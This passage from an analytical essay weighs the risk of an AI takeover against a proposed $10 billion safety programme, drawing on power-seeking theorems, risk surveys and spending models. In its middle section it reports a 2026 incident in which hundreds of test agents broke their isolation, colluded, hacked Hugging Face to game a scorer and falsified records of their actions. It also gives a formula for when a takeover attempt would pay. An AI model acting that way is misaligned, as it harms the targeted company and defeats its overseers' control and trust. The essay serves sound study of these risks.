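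Banks, power companies and armies can also use AI to strengthen their defences. If developers gave them each new model before its general release, they would have time to find and repair security flaws. This works well if the main danger is criminals using older models, but it is risky if the newest model is misaligned, because the defenders would be relying on that model to check their security. They could reduce the risk by using weaker models they understand better, though these might miss flaws that the strongest model could find.

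### Why many goals favour power

The usual reason to expect an AI system to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. If the thesis is right, giving a system a harmless-sounding goal, such as fetching coffee or curing cancer, is not enough to make it safe.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of this argument a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

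power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. A state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well whatever its reward function was.

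"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state with more options tends to have more power. If the paths open from one state include a copy of the paths open from another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards give more power to the first state as to the second. An agent that shuts down stays in one state for good, so most arrangements favour staying on. If rewards are assigned at random to shutdown and nine other outcomes, for instance, shutdown is the best choice only one time in ten.

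### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three easily confused claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent is likely to pursue power, and that it is likely to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that we should fear a takeover has to defend the third claim, but Turner's theorem comes closer to supporting the first.

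He also shows that counting possible states gives odd results. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make AI systems safe, or a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, in which case we can infer little about what it would do from the number of states.

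An agent's values are also not drawn at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, says that if he meets an old lady crossing the street, he could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random from the options. Similarly, developers train AI systems on a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. He complains that many arguments treat AI systems as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't.

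These are good objections to the theorem, but p₃, which is 0.2 in the first worked example, does not require proof that most AI systems would seek power. A single system could take over if its lead were large enough. Thorstad's point about moral understanding is more reassuring, provided that systems that know an action is wrong usually refuse to do it, but in July 2026 a large group of such systems did not refuse.

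### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought.

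The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours the group had found a way to work out the expected answers, but it believed an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had apparently never included such a check, so the agents' existing answers would have passed.

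Nobody had planned their cooperation. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of the work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of 533 agents already communicating before the attack, more than 90% joined it. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their "peers".

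This weakens the reassurance Thorstad takes from GPT-4o's answer, because the agents also made the right moral judgement and then acted against it. But breaking into a company's computers is a far smaller wrong than disempowering humanity, and the agents might have refused to do something worse. METR did not investigate whether they would have.

Experts disagreed about what to call the behaviour. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, said in July that the AI had not "wanted to hack something", in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*. He blamed people for relaxing the usual security controls, underestimating the model and measuring success by whether the agents reached an objective. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", and its report listed reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, among the causes, according to *OpenAI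 offers straight laced postmortem*. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can do harm while pursuing a score without wanting to harm anyone.

*The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* suggests that the agents were seeking approval from the grader. It cites experiments in which models trained for capability, but not yet for safety, became more likely to side with a grader against the user or developer. The essay acknowledges that this does not prove what caused the break-in. Whatever the cause, the agents sought access to other people's computers as a means to a very modest goal. This is real evidence for the second of Thorstad's three claims, that agents may pursue power because it is useful, but much weaker evidence for the third.

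The incident also shows that separate agents can form a large organisation within days, so developers cannot assume that a thousand copies will act independently. But most of the activity came from a single internal model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. The incident therefore provides very little evidence about whether systems from rival companies would cooperate against humans.

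The agents were also a long way from taking over the world. Their activity fell sharply after OpenAI's runs of many of them ended on 12 July, and by the 13th they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Some had learned to falsify records of their own actions, but the cases METR found were small tests, and Greenblatt says agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A group trying to stay hidden from people would have behaved very differently, and the investigation cannot show how well such a group would have done.

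### When an attempt would pay

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the argument from power. He considers agents that are given random goals and choose whatever has the best expected result by those goals. These agents tend to prefer positions from which they can bring about a wider range of outcomes. But he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict their choices in every case. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants protection from the worst ones, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants a chance at the few it values.

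The exception is nearly absolute power, which would attract almost any such agent because an agent that had it could get whatever it wanted. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks the argument may predict very little. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore connected, because a system is more likely to try to take over if it has a good chance of succeeding.

A simple calculation shows how strong the connection is. Let 1 be the value to an AI system of a successful takeover, c the value of continuing to cooperate, and f the value of a failed attempt. If cooperating is better than failing, the system gains from trying when its chance of success is greater than

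(c − f) / (1 − f)

If cooperation gives the system 90% of what it could get by taking over, and failure gives it nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If cooperation gives it 10%, a chance above 10% is enough. Better defences can therefore discourage a takeover attempt as well as make it less likely to succeed.

Deterrence works less well if a failed takeover would leave the system only slightly worse off than cooperating. If success is worth 1, cooperation 0.5 and failure 0.45, the system should try whenever its chance of success is above about 9%. The agents that risked their own tasks for the group might be an example, since a failure by one of them did the group very little harm. Threatening to switch off individual copies would hardly deter a system that could lose them without much harm to its goals.

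Tarsney leaves open whether training will make AI systems unwilling to seek power, or align them well enough that their power would do no harm. He doesn't claim that developers will give them random goals, but he notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent system seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Whether a useful AI needs to remove us

Gans gives a reason to think that cooperation would be very valuable to a superintelligent system. Humans refuse to slow AI down because they value it so much. If they value a superintelligence even more, they will have no reason to threaten it, so it will have no need to kill them in self-defense, which is the motive that people who fear extinction often suppose it would have. He accepts that this protection would end if the system stopped being useful. He is more worried about people using AI to do harm before any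 superintelligence exists.

He is answering the fear of a system that only wants to survive. Growiec and Prettner point out that a conflict over energy or computing power is enough for a takeover, even without hostility. A system that wanted more electricity than people would give it might take more even if nobody had threatened it, just as people clear forests without feeling threatened by the animals living there.

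The value of AI also doesn't protect any particular system. A company replaces a model when it has a better one, and retrains a model whose behaviour customers dislike. If a model wanted to keep its goals or go on acting in the world, the demand for better AI would threaten it. Companies could promise to store old models instead of deleting them, which might satisfy a model that cared only about its own survival, but not one that still had work it wanted to do.

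## How likely a takeover is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

No AI system has ever taken over the world, so every published probability of a takeover is somebody's judgement. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Alexander, thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, while many experienced forecasters put it well below 1%. These estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they have been answering different questions.

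### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in 2024 and released it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In that round, 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

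In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered the most general version of that question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Kauk calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that the middle 90% of these answers ranged from 0 to 70%.

Differences in wording could explain why the typical answer rose from 5% in 2023 to at least 10% in 2024. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers already gave at least 10%, depending on the question. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, and its median was 10%, twice that of the general version. Yet the narrower outcome can't be more probable than the general one, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could bring it about. Different people answered the two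 versions, so no respondent was inconsistent, but mentioning loss of control seems to have made the outcome feel more likely.

The risk estimates have also been oddly stable. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, the same as in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for human-level AI then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. Yet the typical risk estimate stayed at 5%. This is defensible, because the question has no deadline and so an earlier date need not change the answer. But many respondents may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, though not negligible".

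Only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that unworried researchers were less likely to open the survey, but credited the organisers with trying to limit this bias. In the extreme case where nobody who stayed away would have answered 5% or more, only 7 or 8 in every 100 researchers invited would have given that answer. The true share is probably much closer to the published figure, but nobody knows how close. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the questions for steering respondents towards extinction scenarios. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part, and refusals like his leave a larger share of worried researchers in the sample.

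A team at University College London got a different picture when it asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title with "our survey suggests not". The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening already.

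Self-selected groups give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at an event on the subject at Harvard nearly the same question, and their mean answer before it began was 50.5%.

### What forecasters answered

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought specialists in various dangers together with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

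According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the superforecasters still saw a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while the specialists saw a 20% chance. For extinction, the superforecasters said 1% and the specialists 6%. The specialists' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but six times theirs for extinction, so the two groups disagreed largely about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone.

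The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a newer panel, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk rises because faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before one so large could happen.

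| Who answered | When | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | The same | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Over half gave at least 10% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, slow progress | Median 2% |
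| Expert panel | 2026 | The same, rapid progress | Median 10% |

Some alarming figures are for disasters much smaller than a takeover. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. Many risk-management frameworks classify a chance that high as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But financial losses of 100 billion dollars, a ten-thousandth of the loss from a takeover in the first worked example, were enough to count as catastrophic.

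### The missing question

None of these figures is an estimate of how likely a takeover is. The survey question about extinction or disempowerment also covers a virus that terrorists design with AI's help. The tournament's question leaves out a takeover that people survive, and the 2026 panel's question leaves out one that kills less than a tenth of the population.

The figures also don't give the probability of a sudden takeover, which the argument about having no time to react requires. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013 on how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The experts expected it in less than 30 years, which could mean a takeoff of a month or of a generation. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading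 researchers in 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviews can show how these researchers reason, but the group is too small to provide a probability.

The survey doesn't give a probability of sudden AI takeover, but its 5% median allows a rough estimate. If four-fifths of that 5% is takeover rather than misuse by humans, and a quarter of such takeovers would be sudden, the probability is 1%. Both fractions are guesses, and a different guess about suddenness could easily change the result by a factor of five.

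The period an estimate covers also matters. Money spent over the next ten years does most to address dangers in the next few decades, and most of a 5% risk with no end date may come later.

### The argument that the numbers are worthless

The fullest case against using such estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar past cases, a tested theory, or a good record of earlier forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction by AI have none of these.

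Car insurers can estimate risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. People looking for cases similar to an AI catastrophe have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in estimating whether humans would lose control of a superintelligence. Asteroids are the exception among existential risks, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to the large ones nobody has seen. AI incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face can't yet be used this way, because no theory connects the failures of a weak system to those of a much stronger one.

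Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that scoring people's other forecasts can't expose a habit of overrating rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart by a standard score.

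That is too pessimistic, because a test can concentrate on rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. The forecaster would expect about three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%, so seeing none would be good evidence that the estimates were too high. The harder problem, which they also raise, is that skill at forecasting rare floods or coups may not carry over to superintelligent machines.

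Averaging many people's guesses doesn't help if they have all heard the same earlier guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that published medians would become anchors, so that later estimates might converge without new evidence. Something like this has happened with language models. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 of them. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

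### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

The tournament's participants have a poor record of predicting AI progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, found that both the superforecasters and the specialists had generally underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025.

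This weakens the most reassuring figure in the table. If the superforecasters' 0.38% assumed slow progress, and rapid progress raises the risk fivefold, as the 2026 panel's answers imply, the corrected figure is about 2%. The correction is crude because the ratio comes from different people answering a different question. It also adjusts only for the superforecasters' view of how fast AI improves. A forecaster can be badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics contests and still be right that a capable system would not try to seize power.

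### Deciding without a good number

A government that turns down the 10-billion-dollar programme is also acting on a probability, even if no official writes it down. It is betting that the programme would reduce the chance of a takeover by too little to justify the price. Unreliable estimates are therefore a poor reason on their own either to spend or not to spend.

Writing in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be to change what people do. For the United States, the break-even risk reduction is about 3 in a million. If the risk is 3%, as the AI experts estimate, the programme has to remove 0.01% of it to break even. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, it has to remove 0.08%. The choice between these estimates therefore doesn't always affect the decision. Someone who expects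 the programme to remove a quarter of 1% of the risk should approve it on either estimate, and someone who expects it to remove a thousandth of 1% should reject it on either.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61% of the national security leaders surveyed thought the chance of AI causing a catastrophe had already reached or passed the level at which they would question a continued push for American leadership in AI. They answered before the year's incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

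Estimates also need a clear baseline for how much prevention they assume. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the chance of an asteroid destroying humanity might be nearly zero if people are sure to deflect it, but that cancelling the deflection for that reason would be a mistake. Similarly, a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1% may be assuming that governments will spend heavily to prevent it. The reader thought that AI, unlike asteroids, has no natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of their ordinary business.

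Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about coercion. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong reason not to ban open AI models based on someone's 10% estimate, but a much weaker reason not to spend 29 dollars per American, a sum that legislatures regularly commit on disputed forecasts. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but another reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

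Replacing the numbers with words would make the debate less clear. Critics who mock the "charade of quantification" do have a good example in Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist with a 15% estimate of doom. But verbal estimates are even harder to interpret. In September 2026 Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. His readers could not tell whether he meant 1% or 50% until November, when he put the chance of a takeover within a year at 10%.

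### Very small chances of very large losses

Critics often compare the case for spending to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite. In this comparison, the loss from a takeover replaces the reward.

Whether this comparison is fair depends on the probability of a takeover. If each of the 8 billion people alive is valued at 10 million dollars, the deaths of all of them would cost 80,000 trillion dollars. If the chance of a takeover that kills everyone is one in a billion, removing that risk completely is worth 80 million dollars, and the 10-billion-dollar programme costs 125 times as much. The programme would break even only if its supporters counted about a trillion people, nearly all of them unborn, and assumed that the money would remove the risk completely. Nobody could tell whether the programme would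 lower a risk that small or accidentally raise it slightly.

If the probability of a takeover is 1%, the expected loss is 800 trillion dollars, and the programme is worth its cost if it removes at least 1/80,000 of that risk. This holds without counting any loss to people not yet born.

The difference also matters when a government faces many dangers at once. Spending 10 billion dollars on each of ten thousand unrelated one-in-a-billion dangers would cost 100 trillion dollars, roughly a year's output of the world economy, to guard against a one-in-100,000 chance that any of them would ever happen. A government that ignored a hundred unrelated 1% dangers would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one. People insure houses and strengthen dams against risks of about 1%.

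The objection still has some force at a risk of 1%, because the government is paying only for a reduction in that risk. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that spending 10 billion dollars lowers the risk by 25 in a million, so the money will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Governments accept such odds elsewhere. Chevalier estimates that ten years of asteroid defence lowered the risk to Americans by 12 in a million. But astronomers can show that finding asteroids helps, and nobody has comparable evidence for the 25-in-a-million reduction.

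### A sceptic and a believer

The premise chain shows where disagreement matters most. The sceptic's and the believer's numbers in the table below are invented, but they stay within the range of views people hold. The sceptic and the believer both accept the first worked example's loss of 1,000 trillion dollars. The believer's figure for premise 5 is what Shulman and Thornley's 25 in a million comes to if the risk is 1%. The sceptic's figure is a tenth of what Jones's baseline curve implies.

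| Premise | Sceptic | Believer | Believer's number divided by sceptic's | Benefit if the believer adopts only this number from the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ability rises very fast | 0.02 | 0.4 | 20 | 10 billion dollars |
| 2. A leading system could overpower everyone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 40 billion |
| 3. It tries to | 0.02 | 0.5 | 25 | 8 billion |
| 4. Nobody can respond adequately | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 125 billion |
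| 5. Share of the risk that the money removes | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400 | 250 | 0.8 billion |

The believer puts the chance of a sudden takeover at 8% and the benefit of the programme at 200 billion dollars, twenty times its cost. The sceptic puts the chance at one in 50,000 and the benefit at 200,000 dollars. Their estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of a million, although they differ by no more than a factor of 25 on any single premise about the danger.

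Premise 5 affects the answer most. If the sceptic used Jones's figure unchanged, the gap on this premise would shrink to 25, the same as on premise 3. But a sceptic may also think the money would remove none of the danger, which makes the benefit zero however great the danger is. Premise 4 hardly matters, because the sceptic already gives it an even chance and no probability can exceed 1. Evidence about speed is about as useful for this decision as evidence about what AI systems would try to do, since either can reduce the believer's estimate of the benefit to roughly the cost.

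A government that can't choose between the believer and the sceptic could average their estimates. If it gives the believer a 10% chance of being right and the sceptic 90%, the expected benefit is 20 billion dollars, and the spending would break even if the believer's chance were 5%. Bates is wary of such averages. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* multiplies uncertain probabilities and puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates argues that when each step is uncertain by orders of magnitude, a few high-risk possibilities raise the mean, so it misrepresents the world people most likely live in.

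That is a fair complaint about a forecast, but the mean is usually the right figure for deciding on a purchase, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance while expecting no fire. However, the average reflects the believer's optimism about the spending as well as fears about the danger. Even if the government accepts everything the believer thinks about the danger, and the sceptic is right only about premise 5, the benefit is at most $800 million, and the programme costs more than twelve times that.

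## What billions would buy and whether they would lower the risk

The sceptic and the believer disagree most about premise 5, the share of the risk that the money removes. No published study uses data to estimate how much a dollar of safety spending lowers the chance of a takeover. It is easier to find out what people spend now, what more money would buy, and what might go wrong.

### Current spending

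Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. The 2025 figure was about a third of its giving to all causes that year, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts at just over $1 billion.

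AI safety may receive much more money. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). His projection covers all causes. If a twentieth of that money went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year. The projection also assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell shares to the public, which Anthropic has now done. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI, promised $25 billion in October 2025 for curing diseases and for resilience to AI, but it did not say how it would divide the money or when it would spend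 it.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the campaign to prevent human extinction from AI, has counted $2.88 billion in funding for that campaign. Her total combines past grants with projections, so it can't be compared with a yearly budget.

Governments spend less. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies that test AI models, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025.

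Companies disclose very little about their safety budgets. Gan reports that Anthropic estimates safety work took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter, and at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year was for uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73% was for research, safety work used about $240 million of computing in the quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because the 73% also includes free users and internal services. Even so, one company may be spending several hundred million dollars a year on computing for safety, not counting salaries. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible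 in 2024.

Mills cites $7 trillion of investment in AI over the next five years, or about $3.8 billion a day. The whole $10 billion programme would cost less than three days of that investment. The industry could clearly afford it, but that is no evidence that the programme would work.

The growth in giving weakens one argument for public money. Shulman and Thornley were writing about a field that spent less than $100 million a year. Suppose again that benefits rise with the square root of spending. Adding $10 billion over ten years to a field that already spends $1 billion a year then achieves a little over half as much as adding it to one that spends $100 million. Their risk reduction of 25 in a million falls to 14 in a million, or to 7 if other funders reach $5 billion a year. The programme would still be worth its cost to Americans if each life is valued at $10 million, since that requires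 a reduction of only 3 in a million, but the margin would be much smaller.

### Researchers, inspectors and security

Ten billion dollars would employ 2,000 researchers for ten years at $500,000 a year each. Organisations in the field get plenty of applications from bright young people, but they find it much harder to hire people who can lead a team and choose what it should work on. Those people take years to train, which may be too long. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably become able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027. If that is right, or if a takeoff lasts only weeks, lowering the risk would depend on the researchers already at work.

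AI companies can add experienced people to safety work faster because they already employ them. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Each move strengthens safety work and also slows capability work. A government could probably get this result more easily with a rule than with a grant.

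Independent testing is cheap. Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. Ten billion dollars would pay for more than 270 such grants, far more than anyone could use. Testers lack access to the companies and the power to make them act. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent auditors to assess their controls. The three investigators spent six days on their investigation at OpenAI. If a takeoff lasted only weeks, an outside investigation of that length would use up much of the time, so inspectors would have to be inside the companies already, with somebody ready to act on what they found.

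Far more money could be spent on security. Its main purpose is to stop anyone from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who got them could ignore any agreement to slow down. Protecting weights requires special hardware, secure buildings and staff who accept slower ways of working, and companies know how to buy most of this. Once in place, these protections work however fast the takeoff is, but they do less against a misaligned model that the company itself has given access.

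Barriers outside AI companies, such as offline backups and DNA-order screening, also have to be in place before a takeover attempt. Funding for some of them is growing. Coefficient Giving raised its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

### Computing power for safety research

Gan's model, in which safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, makes a remarkable promise, and it is worth seeing where the numbers come from. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. The takeoff lasts 18 months and ends with AI that outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At any moment the danger per month is

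(danger from running the current model + danger from making it stronger) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. At the usual 5% share, S grows by 0.086 a month, so safety research halves the remaining danger about every eight months. Half of that learning needs no computing power of its own, because the company learns from models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share, so a share four times as large doubles it.

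Customers then give up 11.5% of their services during the takeoff. If the company spreads the extra safety research evenly over time, its safety share rises to 14.8% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. It does better by starting early, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger and the company gives up less while its models are weak and it has few computers. In one version, safety gets 25.8% of the computing power for roughly the first year and 5% after that, which lowers the risk to 52%. Adjusting the share in twelve steps lowers it to 51%.

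Returns fall steeply after that. Tripling the sacrifice to 34.5% of services lowers the risk from 51% to 36%, and then doubling that sacrifice lowers the risk only to 30%.

One judgement drives these results more than any other. The AI Futures Project supposed that strict safety rules would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. The model therefore begins with the belief that safety research works very well. It also assumes that

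- lessons from weaker models keep their full value for stronger ones;
- the danger ends when the takeoff does;
- the company obeys the rules;
- no rival changes its plans in response.

The second assumption matters a lot. In one of Gan's tests, where danger continues after the takeoff, a fixed plan with the same 11.5% sacrifice leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

The model has no prices, but its safety share can be roughly converted into dollars. If the company's computing bill starts at Anthropic's $5.56 billion a quarter and doubles every six months, as computing power does in the model, the company spends about $49 billion in the first year or so of the takeoff. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25.8% takes about a fifth of that, or $10 billion, which is the price of the programme. On Gan's figures, $10 billion would remove 23 percentage points of risk, about 9,000 times Shulman and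 Thornley's figure of 25 in a million.

That gap is a reason to try less generous assumptions. The table changes only the model's assumption about how much researchers learn from the extra computing power.

| Extra learning compared with Gan's assumption | Risk, starting from 75% | Risk removed, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 52% | 4,700 in a million |
| A tenth | 73% | 610 in a million |
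| A hundredth | 74.8% | 63 in a million |
| A thousandth | 74.98% | 6 in a million |

Even the bottom row is above the 3 in a million needed to justify the spending for the United States, and the second row is above the 240 in a million needed to beat malaria nets. So someone who accepts the model's structure can be very pessimistic about safety research and still support the spending. But the structure is the model's weak point. If lessons from today's models are worthless for superintelligent ones, as Yudkowsky fears, the right entry is zero. And if five companies are about equally likely to lose control, each needs its own extra computing power, so the bill is five times as large.

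A takeoff of weeks would leave little time to learn. At the model's rate, ordinary safety research removes about 8% of the danger in a month, and research with a 25.8% share removes about 13%, so almost all the benefit would have to come from work done before the takeoff began.

Taking the computing power from customers may also be a mistake. Gan finds that getting it by slowing capability research costs less when that research uses more than 64% of a company's computing power, and Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that its research may exceed that share. If so, a legal limit on capability research could achieve much of what the programme would pay for.

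### Buying time

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He adds that no incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

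Lifland reports a much smaller number from the AI Futures Project's model, in which Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and kept doing research. In Gan's model, a company that halves its capability research finishes an 18-month takeoff only 4.1 months late, because its growing supply of computing power makes up part of the loss.

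Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that the effect on the arrival of superintelligence would be modest, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cause a larger delay by having companies move computing power from capability research to customers and safety work.

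The last column below shows how much danger each delay would remove at Gan's learning rate, assuming safety research continues as usual during that time.

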